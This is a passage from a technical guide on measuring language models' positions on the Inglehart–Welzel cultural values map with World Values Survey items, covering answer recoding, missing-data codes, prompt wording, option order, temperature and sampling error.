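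Reversed items in the human file are easy to find by comparing each item's mean with a published one. The mean for the God item should be near 7.7, and a reversed column would give about 3.3. This check fails for the autonomy index because its mean is so close to 0 that reversing the index hardly changes it. For that index, the researcher can look up a few respondents who chose religious faith and obedience but neither of the other two scored qualities, and confirm that their score is −2.

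An invented answer sheet is more useful than human means for checking the model's answers, because human means can't expose a reversal in them. The most traditional and survival-minded respondent has these codes, in the order of the table: 4, 2, 1, 3, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, −2. The researcher writes these answers as a model would give them, such as "B" for trust, and runs them through the whole recoding script. Any code that comes out differently identifies a faulty item. The imagined model wouldn't reveal a reversed E018, because its answer of 2 stays 2 in either direction.

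Replies left as letters usually cause a visible failure, since software can't subtract a mean from "A". The program stops, or it records a missing value and the model has no position. Tao and colleagues mention converting the replies on petitions and the two indices but not those on trust, which are also letters, so anyone who follows their description literally will run into this problem.

The failure is harder to see if the software numbers the letters itself, because many programming tools count from 0. Trust is then coded as 0 or 1 instead of 1 or 2, and petitions as 0, 1 or 2 instead of 1, 2 or 3. The imagined model's answer "most people can be trusted" would move from 1.6 to 3.8 standard deviations below the human mean, far below any score a person could get. A 0 on any item other than Y003 is therefore always an error.

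Punctuation can corrupt the indices. A spreadsheet set to a language with decimal commas may read the goals "2,4" as the number 2.4. On the list of qualities, "Determination, perseverance" is a single choice, but a script that splits replies at commas counts two. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that problems like these explain some of the variation in GPT-4o's answers, which varied much more than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o may have rephrased or hedged its numbers in ways that their software read as different answers, though they have no direct evidence of this.

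### Missing-data codes that look like answers

Survey files use negative numbers for missing answers. The usual set is −1 for "don't know", −2 for "no answer", −3 for "not applicable", −4 for "not asked" and −5 for "missing". Software treats these codes as very low scores unless it is set up to handle them as missing answers.

In the fourth-wave file for the statistics program Stata, 3,310 respondents, or 5.5 percent of the sample, have the code −5 for a missing answer. IHSN's *Post-materialist index (4-item) (Y002)* (2021) counts all of them as valid. Including them lowers the mean of Y002 from 1.78 to 1.40 and raises the standard deviation from 0.62 to 1.66. The imagined model's score of 3 then falls from 2.0 standard deviations above the mean to 1.0. In the sixth-wave file for SPSS, IHSN counts the −5 codes as invalid, so the same commands can give a correct mean with one file and a wrong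 one with another.

Deleting every negative number distorts the autonomy index, where −1 and −2 are valid scores. In the fourth wave, 22,026 people had one of these scores, according to IHSN's *Autonomy Index (Y003)* (2021). They make up 39 percent of everyone with a valid score, and all of them lean towards obedience and faith. Deleting them raises the mean from −0.12 to 0.67. A model that names none of the four scored qualities gets 0, which is then 0.9 standard deviations below the human average instead of just above it, so the model appears traditional.

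The deletion also affects the country data, because Tao and colleagues' rule gives a position only to respondents with all ten answers. Each country would lose its most traditional respondents on this item, and the most traditional countries would lose the largest share. The minimum of the Y003 column should be −2. A minimum of −5 means that missing codes remain in the data, and a minimum of 0 means that the cleaning has removed real answers.

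### Qualities rated singly, and lists of different lengths

Asking a model about each child quality separately gives yes-or-no replies that are easier to process than a list, but it removes the limit of five choices, which forces people to leave out qualities they also value. A model that considers independence, determination, faith and obedience all important scores 2 − 2 = 0, regardless of which it would have dropped under the limit. Replies that approve of more than five qualities, or scores of 0 across many models, suggest this error. *Accurate in space* shows the models the whole list for this reason, even though it asks them for the percentage of a population that would name each quality.

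Those percentages were too low for all four scored qualities. The models' percentages averaged 34.5 for independence, compared with 49.7 in the surveys, and 31.3 for obedience, compared with 37.9. Two of the qualities raise the index and two lower it, so the shortfalls nearly cancel out, and the index can look plausible despite large errors in the percentages. The models' percentages imply an average index of 0.04, close to the human average of 0.07.

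The list of qualities has changed between waves. According to the appendix of *Accurate in space*, it had ten qualities in waves 4 and 5. Wave 6 added "self-expression" at the end, and wave 7 dropped it and put "good manners" at the top. (The study's main text gives ten for wave 6 as well.) Tao and colleagues' prompt uses the eleven qualities of wave 7, but the WVS answers used to build their axes come from all three lists. An extra quality gives respondents another option for a limited number of choices, so the human and model scores aren't perfectly comparable even when the coding is correct.

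The larger danger is that "good manners" moved every other quality down one position in wave 7. The four qualities that count toward the score were in positions 1, 7, 8 and 10 through wave 6 and are now in positions 2, 8, 9 and 11. If the imagined model answered with numbers from the wave 7 list, it would reply 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A script written for the older lists would find nothing at positions 1, 7 and 10, and would read the 8, which now stands for determination, as religious faith. The score would be −1 instead of +2. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for the names of the qualities, as Tao and colleagues do. When replies are numbers, researchers can translate them into names and read a few.

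### Questions that presuppose a life

Correct codes don't help with items that ask about something the model lacks. If a model answers that it has signed a petition, it gets the same 1 as a person who remembers signing one. "Might do" would get a 2, close to the human mean, so the false answer moves the model's score on this item 1.2 standard deviations further towards self-expression than "might do" would. The happiness item raises a similar problem, since the model has no life as a whole to assess.

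For the national pride item, interviewers name the nationality ("How proud are you to be French?"), and the seventh wave has a fifth code for respondents who don't hold it. In Andorra, 52.4 percent of the sample gave that answer, according to IHSN's *National pride (Q254)* (2023). Tao and colleagues ask the model how proud it is "to be your nationality" and offer only the four degrees of pride, so it must invent a nationality or break the format. AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question throughout Nguyen and Ahmad's tests.

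The fifth code can also be misread in the human data, because it looks like one more step down from "not at all proud". Among the 477 Andorrans who rated their pride, the mean is 1.55, the same as the international average. Counting the 5s as ratings raises the mean to 3.36, a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations. Andorra was the second-closest country to GPT-4o in Tao and colleagues' results, so this mistake could change which countries appear closest to a model.

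*Accurate in space* leaves out national pride whenever its prompt names no country, on the grounds that the item is then undefined. It keeps the post-materialist item, although that question asks about the aims of "this country" and so also needs a named country. Dropping an item avoids assigning the model an answer it cannot give, but the position is then computed from fewer answers and is comparable only with human positions computed without that item.

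*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* replaces direct questions with dilemmas, partly because models often reply that they have no personal beliefs. In its example, a question about religion becomes a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. When 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both versions, their direct answers were significantly related to their dilemma choices on only six of the ten items. For the other four, there is little reason to code a dilemma choice as if it were an answer to the original question.

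Even a small rewording can matter. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes refused the original question. The item's median noise-to-signal ratio was 1.45 with that wording and fell to 0.95 when they returned to the survey's wording.

Asking the model how a population would answer avoids treating it as if it had lived a life, and the codes still apply. The result is the model's estimate of other people's values. In *Accurate in space*, the models' average for national pride was 1.53, close to the surveys' 1.55. For petitions it was 1.94, compared with 2.20 in the surveys, so the models overestimated people's readiness to sign.

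## Wording the prompt

Tao and colleagues' prompt for each item has two parts. The first is the respondent descriptor, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The second contains the survey question, the permitted answers and the instructions for replying. For the happiness item, the instructions are to reply with a number from the four-point scale and give no reasons, and they end with "Your score number:".

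Most chat models accept a system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, and a user prompt, which makes the request. Tao and colleagues put the descriptor in the system prompt and everything else in the user prompt. For GPT-3, the oldest of their five models, they combined both into one user prompt. They revised the reply instructions item by item until the models reliably returned a bare answer. Telling a model not to give reasons makes its replies easier for software to read, but also stops it from reasoning in writing before it answers. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ahmad ran the ten items without the instruction against giving reasons, so its effect on a model's position is unknown.

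### Ten descriptors and three tones

Nine of Tao and colleagues' ten descriptors combine "average", "typical" or no adjective with "human being", "person" or "individual". The tenth is "a world citizen". They saw no systematic pattern in the effects of the wordings, and averaged the ten positions to get one point per model. They tested GPT-3 with only the first descriptor because OpenAI retired the model before they could try the others. They point out that this was not a comprehensive test. Most of the descriptors are near-synonyms, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

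Nguyen and Ahmad changed more. They put the ten items to twelve models: nine small open models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote each of the ten descriptors in three tones. The table shows the first prompt in each tone, starting after the statement that the model is an average human being.

| Tone | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "responding to the following survey question" |
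| Friendly | "Please take a moment to share your honest thoughts on the following survey question." |
| Combative | "Answer the following survey question directly and decisively." |

Each model answered the same ten items, with identical wording, under thirty system prompts, giving 300 answers per model. To measure random variation, the first neutral prompt was repeated ten times, giving another 100 answers per model.

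Nguyen and Ahmad averaged each model's positions within a tone and measured how far the friendly and combative averages were from the neutral one. This gave the shifts of 2.41 map units for Mistral-7B and 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 2.39 units apart in the neutral tone, so changing the tone moved Mistral-7B about as far as those two models are from each other. These distances can't be compared directly with Tao and colleagues'. Nguyen and Ahmad fitted their axes to the averages of 88 countries but rescaled the scores with constants meant for individual respondents, which probably stretches the distances on their map.

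The item-level figures help explain the two extremes. Mistral-7B gave a readable answer on the importance of God under only 18 of the 30 prompts, and those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale. Part of its shift may therefore depend on which prompts produced a readable answer. Qwen2.5-3B's readable answers were identical across prompts on nine items and varied only on homosexuality. Its vertical coordinate of 3.96 is still too high to fit on Nguyen and Ahmad's chart, so this stability is not evidence of accuracy.

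Both the friendly and the combative tone also moved the average model towards self-expression and secular-rational values, so the effects of tone did not cancel out across models. The combative tone raised the average model's vertical coordinate by 0.51.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed with the prompt's wording on only some items. Its answers on happiness and trust never changed. On homosexuality (F118), Nguyen and Ahmad used its answer to the first neutral prompt as the reference, and 25 of the other 29 prompts produced a different answer. That count includes changes of a single point, and the standard deviation across all thirty prompts was 1.23 points. Still, a researcher who used only the first prompt would have recorded an answer that Claude rarely gave.

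Some features of the study make its results hard to interpret. The tones change what the prompt asks for as well as how it asks, because a request for "honest thoughts" invites a personal opinion more than the neutral version does. The friendly and combative sentences also differ from one descriptor to the next, and the item-level spreads pool all thirty prompts, so they don't separate the effect of a descriptor from that of a tone. Nguyen and Ahmad give conflicting accounts of the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) for the three commercial models, so those models' variation across prompts may be partly random. GPT-4o's answers on the post-materialist index have a reported standard deviation of 1.14, but thirty scores between 1 and 3 can't have one above about 1.02, so Nguyen and Ahmad must have coded this item in some other way.

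### An average person, "you" or a population

Even a perfectly informed model should answer differently when the prompt refers to "an average human being", "you" or "a population of adults". These wordings pose different questions, although they may look like three ways of leaving the respondent unspecified.

On the trust item, for example, "most people can be trusted" is coded 1 and "you need to be very careful with people" is coded 2, so the mean of 1.72 in the survey data behind *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* implies that 72 percent of respondents chose "careful". If a prompt asks for the answer of an average human being, the model has to predict one person's answer, and the best prediction is 2. If it asks how a population of adults would answer, the model has to estimate percentages, and the correct ones average 1.72, which is 0.6 human standard deviations lower. If the prompt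 asks "you", it calls for a self-report, and the survey contains no correct answer to check it against.

A model that gave exactly the human mean on every item would have z-scores of 0, and the rescaling constants would put it at (0.38, −0.01), near the middle of the map. Whole-number answers would move it slightly. GPT-4o's point is next to Finland's, although the descriptor specified an average human being. The model may be wrong about how the average person would answer, or the descriptor may have little effect and the answers may mostly reflect the model's own lean from training. The coordinates do not distinguish between these explanations.

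The ten descriptors mix these tasks. Six describe an average or typical person, and three mention only a human being, a person or an individual, which is closer to asking for a self-report. The remaining one, "a world citizen", suggests someone with weak national ties and could affect the answer on national pride. Rajesh (2026), in *Prompt and Prejudice*, found that even a person's name influenced models' answers, though less reliably than naming a country did.

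Estimates of a population may be less sensitive to wording. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* uses one fixed system prompt and cites Liu and colleagues, who found that percentages from the original and reworded prompts correlated above 0.96 on WVS items. However, a correlation doesn't detect a shift that affects all answers equally, and this one compares answers to items, not positions on the map.

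### The order and labels of the options

The effects of tone on a model's position on the map have been measured directly. The best evidence on option order, answer format and language comes from individual survey questions, so their effects on a model's position have to be inferred.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys. They presented each question's four-point scale in both ascending and descending order, and required the model to reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions. That threshold is low, about a third of a step on a four-point scale, so fairly small format effects can be as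 large as real differences between countries.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports an average shift of about 0.20 on the same kind of scale when the order of the options was reversed, with models favouring the later ones. On the ten-point item for homosexuality, that would be 1.8 points, or a little over half a human standard deviation. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found a mild preference in the opposite direction. Seventeen models chose among ten options, each representing a different culture, and for nine of the cultures they chose the option disproportionately often when it came first. For Confucian Asia, the first position received 15.6 percent of the choices, compared with the 10 percent expected if position made no difference.

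The labels on answer options can affect a model's choice separately from their position. *GYROval* (2026) reviews evidence that models prefer certain option letters, including a finding that 43 models favoured "A" even when researchers randomised the order of the options. It concludes that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still disputed.

A preference for the letter "A" would push a model towards self-expression on the map, because option A is the self-expression answer on both lettered items in Tao and colleagues' prompt, trust and petitions. A model that switched from B to A on trust because of the letter alone would move 2.2 human standard deviations on that item. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ahmad reversed the options, so some of the lean towards self-expression that both found could come from the labels. The labels can hardly explain all of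 it, because several models also gave the highest possible rating for homosexuality, an item that uses numbers.

The ten-point items have a similar inconsistency. The homosexuality prompt describes "never justifiable" first and "always justifiable" last, while the abortion prompt does the reverse. A model that favours the end described last would therefore look more tolerant of homosexuality and less tolerant of abortion. The God item describes "not at all important" last, so the same bias would make the model look more secular.

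The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders, convert the answers back to the original codes and average them. *GYROval* describes this as the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text. When researchers can read a model's internal probabilities, they can drop the option letters and compare the probability of each option's text. In one of the tests *GYROval* cites, this reduced a measure of option bias in GPT-3.5 from 5.5 to 1.0.

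### One item at a time or all ten together

Tao and colleagues put one item in each prompt, whereas a survey respondent answers them all in one interview and can remember earlier replies. Asking the items separately stops the answer on God from influencing the answer on abortion, but nothing ties the ten answers to the same imagined person. "An average human being" could be a devout Brazilian on one item and a secular Dane on the next, and the resulting point would represent neither person.

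Asking all ten questions together might make a model's answers more consistent, but then the order of the questions becomes another choice. If a model has just rated God as very important, it may give abortion a low rating to match. This would make its answers look more like a real person's, though partly because its earlier answers are part of its input.

No published study seems to compare the two methods for the ten map items. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) studies question order using pairs of questions, such as whether Tony Blair is honest and trustworthy and whether Gordon Brown is. Until someone runs that comparison, asking the items separately has the practical advantage of making the results comparable with Tao and colleagues'.

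### Forced choice and free answers

A forced choice produces an answer that software can code, but the available options can create an opinion that the model would not otherwise express. Khan and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues that made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not replicate when indifference was added as an option. Only some of the ten map items have a neutral option. The item on more respect for authority includes "don't mind", but the item on trust has only two answers to choose from.

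Free answers remove this pressure, but they must then be matched to the survey's options. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a method that collects an open answer with one prompt, then uses another to have a model judge whether that answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the options. The person or model sorting the answers must decide what a hedged answer means, and any mistakes they make become part of the result.

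Some researchers take a model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the first token (a word or part of a word) of a reply instead of having it write the reply out. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one the model then wrote. The mismatch was larger in models that were worse at following instructions, and written answers changed less when the researchers reordered the options. Two studies of the same small model could therefore report different positions because one used its probabilities and the other used its written answers.

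### The language of the prompt

Tao and colleagues asked the ten items only in English, as did Nguyen and Ahmad, even for models trained heavily on Chinese or Arabic. This avoids differences in translation, but it leaves open whether the models' positions on the axes would have been different in their main language.

The best evidence on prompt language comes from a study that doesn't use the Inglehart–Welzel map, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025). It tested three of OpenAI's models and three of Google's Gemma models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic from the WVS, rather than questioning the model directly. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imaginary reply as for or against, and the researchers could correlate the share in favour on each topic with real national surveys.

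When prompted in English, all six models matched American opinion better than opinion in the other English-speaking countries. In Dutch, five matched the United States better than the Netherlands, and in Danish, three matched it better than Denmark. None did so in Portuguese. Changing the prompt language can therefore change which country a model resembles, but it doesn't reliably make the model resemble the people who speak that language. The highest correlations with national opinion were only around 0.4.

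Rystrøm and colleagues also found that the models' answers to different prompts on the same topic were less consistent than resampled human answers, especially in languages other than English. Noisy answers correlate weakly with every country's answers, so the noise could hide a lean towards the United States in some languages.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* cites two studies from 2025 and 2026 in which changing the prompt language also did not consistently reduce models' Western skew. A translated run would be most informative for the map if it used the wording of the surveys' national questionnaires, since that is what the human respondents answered. The researcher also has to check the language of the replies, because in preliminary tests some Llama and Mistral models either followed instructions poorly or answered in English regardless of the prompt language.

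### Scenarios instead of survey questions

Scenario-based questioning asks a model to make a decision instead of giving an opinion. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to draft dilemmas for all ten items, set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. The researchers selected 600 and used half for the final tests. Each dilemma has two options, one for each end of an axis, and the option labelled A is chosen at random.

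The model doesn't write an answer. The researchers read its internal scores for the letters A and B and convert them into a probability:

P = e^z₊ / (e^z₊ + e^z₋).

Here z₊ is the score for the letter of the secular-rational or self-expression option, and z₋ is the score for the other letter. If z₊ is 2 and z₋ is 1, P is 0.73. The researchers average the probabilities over many dilemmas and rescale the average to the range of the original item. On a ten-point item, an average of 0.73 becomes 1 + 9 × 0.73, or about 7.6.

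The method prevents refusals and evasive middle ratings. When the researchers asked the survey questions directly, 40 percent of the replies from Qwen-3-4B, one of their three small open models, were a 5 or a 6 out of 10. But the method treats a probability as if it were a rating, so a model evenly split between two options gets 5.5, the same as a person who considers God moderately important.

On the map, all three models were further towards secular-rational and self-expression values with dilemmas than with direct questions. Because the answer letters were random, a preference for "A" can't explain this shift. If the dilemmas measure the same values, direct questions may understate how far models lean in that direction.

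The human check gives good support for that on the vertical axis but little on the horizontal one. Among the 65 Vietnamese respondents, direct answers did not significantly predict dilemma choices for national pride or for three items on the horizontal axis (happiness, petitions and the post-materialist index). The happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, so a happy person can still choose duty. Trust, also on the horizontal axis, is one of the six items with a significant relationship, but its correlation is −0.30, which seems to mean that more trusting people chose the trusting option less often. Homosexuality is therefore the only horizontal item whose dilemmas clearly worked as intended.

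People's answers can also change when a question becomes a scenario. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it more strongly when a scenario described it. The researchers suspected that the term was unfamiliar. Countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map are based on direct questions, so a fair comparison would require people in those countries to answer the same scenarios as the models.

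### What to fix and what to vary

When the prompt affects results as much as it does for Mistral-7B, a researcher who tries several prompts and then picks one can end up choosing the result. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend defining the system prompt in advance and reporting at least one alternative. It is most important to fix whose answer the prompt asks for, because a guess about an average person and an estimate for a population answer different questions. Before the first run, researchers should also fix the survey's wording, the language, the reply format and whether questions are asked separately or together.

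The descriptor can then vary within the chosen task. Six of Tao and colleagues' descriptors, those with "average" or "typical", suit a guess about an average person. Using each with the options in both orders gives twelve prompts per item, or 120 per model, twenty more than Tao and colleagues used. Averaging over descriptors alone can't remove an effect of option order, because every prompt would list the options in the same order.

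Reversing the options changes both which answer comes first and which one is labelled A. Averaging the results from the two orders therefore offsets preferences for position and for label, but doesn't show which preference affected the answers. On the ten-point items, the researcher can describe the other end of the scale first without changing the numbers, which avoids recoding the replies. It is best to test tone separately, using the same added sentence with every descriptor, so that the researcher can trace any movement to that sentence. The researcher should report the positions for each order and tone alongside the average, because two points on opposite sides of the map can average to a position that no version of the prompt produced.

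## Sampling answers and setting the temperature

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step of a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature controls how random that pick is. Changing the temperature alone can move a model's position on the map.

### How temperature changes the probabilities

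If the possible tokens have the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability of token i is

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …).

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead.

Suppose a model answers the item on homosexuality (F118) with 10, 8 or 5, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

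| Temperature | Probability of 10 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 5 | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8.9 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8.4 | 1.87 |

A related setting, top_p, restricts sampling to the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. With top_p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, this model could never answer 5, and its mean would rise from 8.9 to 9.3. Tao and colleagues left top_p at 1, which removes no tokens.

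### The favourite answer and the mean

At temperature 0, the model in the example always answers 10, its most probable answer. At temperature 1, the average of many replies approaches 8.9, which is lower by 1.1 points, or about a third of the standard deviation of human answers to this item. How far that moves the model on the map depends on the scoring coefficient, the weight of the item's z-score. The examples here assume a coefficient of 0.35 for all five items on the horizontal axis, roughly what the individual-level loadings imply. A change of one standard deviation on one item then moves the model 1.81 × 0.35, or 0.63 map units. The change of temperature moves it 0.22 units, slightly more than GPT-4o's distance from Finland.

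The gap can be much wider on an item with two options. If a model chooses "most people can be trusted" with a probability of 0.55 and "you need to be very careful" with 0.45, its code is 1 at temperature 0 but averages 1.45 at temperature 1, a gap of a full standard deviation. If an update then reverses the two probabilities, the answer at temperature 0 changes from 1 to 2, which moves the model 1.42 map units, while the change in the mean moves it only 0.14. Temperature 0 therefore hides small changes in a model's probabilities unless they change which option is more likely, in which case it exaggerates them.

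Nguyen and Ahmad found that at temperature 0, Qwen2.5-3B gave the same rating for the importance of God under all thirty prompts, and did the same for abortion. When they ran a single prompt ten times at temperature 1, its ratings on each item had a standard deviation of 0.97 points. Identical replies at temperature 0 are therefore no evidence that the model puts all its probability on one answer.

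Tao and colleagues chose temperature 0 to get the most representative and consistent answers. This makes results easier to reproduce, and generating one reply per prompt takes little compute. But the mean of repeated answers sampled at a temperature above 0 is closer to what the map shows for countries, because a country's position is an average over respondents whose answers differ. The mean also reflects what users encounter over many conversations, since chatbots usually run at a temperature above 0.

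Mixing most probable answers with random draws makes models hard to compare. In Nguyen and Ahmad's table of positions, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B have the same horizontal coordinate, 3.66. Mistral-7B's comes from its most probable answers at temperature 0, whereas GPT-4o's apparently comes from random draws at OpenAI's default temperature.

### When the likeliest token starts an unlikely answer

At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely next token at each step, which may not produce the most likely complete answer. Some models write numbers one digit at a time. If such a model gives 8 a probability of 0.40, 10 a probability of 0.35 and 1 a probability of 0.10, its reply has a 0.45 probability of starting with "1", the first digit of both 10 and 1. At temperature 0 the model therefore writes "1", then "0" as the most likely next token, and answers 10 even though 8 is its most likely answer.

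At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely token at each step, which can miss the most likely complete reply. This can happen more easily with the list of five child qualities than with a shorter reply, because the list runs to many tokens. Suppose the model has a 0.5 probability of starting with "Good manners" and a 0.4 probability of starting with "Independence". After "Good manners", the most likely list has a probability of 0.2. After "Independence", it has a probability of 0.6. The complete lists then have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, but at temperature 0 the model starts with "Good manners" and never produces the more likely list. If the list it writes includes obedience and none of the other three scored qualities, it scores −1 on the autonomy index. The more likely list could score +2 if it includes independence and determination but not obedience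 or religious faith.

Order adds a second problem, because the same five qualities can be listed in 120 orders, each a different string of tokens. A model may give one set of qualities the highest total probability but spread it over so many orders that the most likely single reply contains a different set. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids both problems, because it produces each complete list in proportion to its probability and the coding rule ignores order.

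In practice the autonomy index often stays the same despite this. Seven of eleven models tested by Nguyen and Ahmad got the same index in every run at a fixed prompt, though their lists may still have varied. The eleven exclude Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose repeated runs are uninformative.

### How many samples are enough

An average of random answers has a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. If the researcher asks each item n times in separate prompts, the standard error of the horizontal coordinate is

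SE(x) = 1.81 × √[ Σ (cᵢ sᵢ / σᵢ)² / n ].

Here cᵢ is the scoring coefficient of item i on that axis, sᵢ is the standard deviation of the model's answers between samples, and σᵢ is the human standard deviation. For the vertical coordinate, 1.61 replaces 1.81. The sum covers all ten items, but the example below leaves out those that belong to the other axis because their coefficients are small.

The table combines the human standard deviations from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* with the spreads that Nguyen and Ahmad report for Google's Gemma2-2B over ten runs.

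| Item | Spread of Gemma2-2B's answers | Human standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (A008) | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Trust (A165) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Petitions (E025) | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality (F118) | 0.88 | 3.21 | 0.27 |
| Post-materialist index (Y002) | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |

The squared ratios add up to 2.01. With coefficients of 0.35, a single sample per item has a standard error of 1.81 × 0.35 × √2.01 = 0.90 map units. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so ten samples per item reduce it to 0.28 and 81 reduce it to 0.1. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers to these five items varied only on happiness and homosexuality, the same calculation gives 0.14 with ten samples and 0.1 with 19.

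Trust alone accounts for more than half of Gemma2-2B's sampling variance. Its spread of 0.48 means that seven runs gave one answer and three gave the other, which is as much disagreement as one finds among people on a two-option item. The ratings for homosexuality varied by more points but contribute less to the variance, because human answers to that item vary so widely. Extra runs therefore reduce the error most on trust.

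A researcher can run ten samples per item as a pilot, compute the ratios and solve for n. The result is rough because ten runs give only an approximate spread, and a spread of zero is particularly unreliable. If a model gives its second answer 10 percent of the time, ten runs will show no variation about 35 percent of the time. It also makes little sense to reduce the sampling error far below the effect of rewording the prompt, because more samples of a single wording can't reduce that effect.

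### Averaging points or averaging answers

With repeated samples, the researcher can compute a point for every set of ten answers and average the points, or average the answers to each item and compute one point. Both methods give the same result when every set is complete, because a coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the codes:

x = a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₁₀r₁₀.

The average of such sums is the sum of the averages.

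Averaging the map points from each run gives the same position as averaging the answers first, unless an answer is missing. Suppose a model answers the trust item with 1, 1 and 2 in three runs, and the homosexuality item with 10 and 10 before refusing in the third. The refusal leaves the third run without a point, so averaging points uses only the first two runs, where the mean for trust is 1. Averaging answers includes the third trust answer, which raises the mean to 1.33. The two resulting positions are 0.47 map units apart.

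Dropping the whole third set is also somewhat arbitrary when the items came from separate prompts, because the third reply on trust and the third reply on homosexuality share only a number. In Tao and colleagues' design, the ten answers in a set at least share a descriptor. *Accurate in space* avoids the problem by repeating each item until it has ten usable replies.

Rounding the ten replies on an item to the most common one also breaks the equality. The result is again close to the model's most probable answer, and it loses the information about the mean.

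### Seeds, and settings that have no effect

A seed is a number that starts the software's random number generator. The same seed and settings should reproduce the same reply, and different seeds give fresh random picks. Ten requests at temperature 1 without a seed still give ten random replies, but nobody can reproduce them exactly. At temperature 0, changing the seed does nothing because there is no random pick.

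Nguyen and Ahmad report zero spread between runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all ten items. They attribute this to the lack of a seed setting in Anthropic's interface, call the result "flat by construction" and treat it as a lower bound. But a missing seed alone would not make ten replies identical. Fully deterministic settings would, and they also describe their settings that way, although their accounts of the temperature conflict. Either way, the zeros reflect how they queried Claude rather than how it distributes probability across answers. The zeros also enter Claude's noise-to-signal ratios, which may make it look steadier than it is. GPT-4o-mini had zero spread on eight items too, but its answers on petitions and national pride varied. Its runs therefore involved random sampling, which makes its zeros more informative.

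A requested temperature may also have no effect. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top_p or top_k (a limit on how many tokens the model can choose from), and the service ignores these settings. A researcher who asks for temperature 0 through OpenRouter would record that setting while receiving random replies. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, rejects the request instead, so the researcher learns that the setting isn't supported. A user of the code editor Cursor reported the error message, in which temperature is "deprecated for this model", in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

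Restrictions of this kind began earlier. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't accept both a temperature and a top_p value in the same request. Tao and colleagues' full list of settings includes both.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its answers can also vary because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. The probabilities of the final answer tokens apply only to the reasoning in that run, so the researcher has to generate the whole reply repeatedly to estimate the mean.

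A simple control helps to show whether identical survey answers reflect the model's consistency or the setup. The researcher uses the same script to send a prompt that should produce varied replies, such as a request for a two-line story, ten times. If all ten stories are identical, the settings are deterministic or some part of the system is returning a stored reply, so identical survey answers are not evidence of consistency. If the stories differ although the script requested temperature 0, the interface has probably ignored the setting. Small variations can still occur at temperature 0, because rounding in the provider's computations can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens the model selects.

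### Asking for percentages

Asking the model to state a distribution replaces many short replies with one longer one. *Accurate in space* gives the model a survey question and a description of a population, and asks for the probability of each answer. For the ten-point question about homosexuality, the model returns ten numbers that add up to 1. A reply of 60 percent for 10, 30 percent for 8 and 10 percent for 5 gives a mean of 8.9. Estimating that mean from ten answers drawn at random from the same distribution would leave a standard error of 0.5 points.

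The stated percentages still vary from one request to the next, so the researchers repeated each request ten times and averaged the distributions. If the stated mean varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points (an invented figure), the average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.1.

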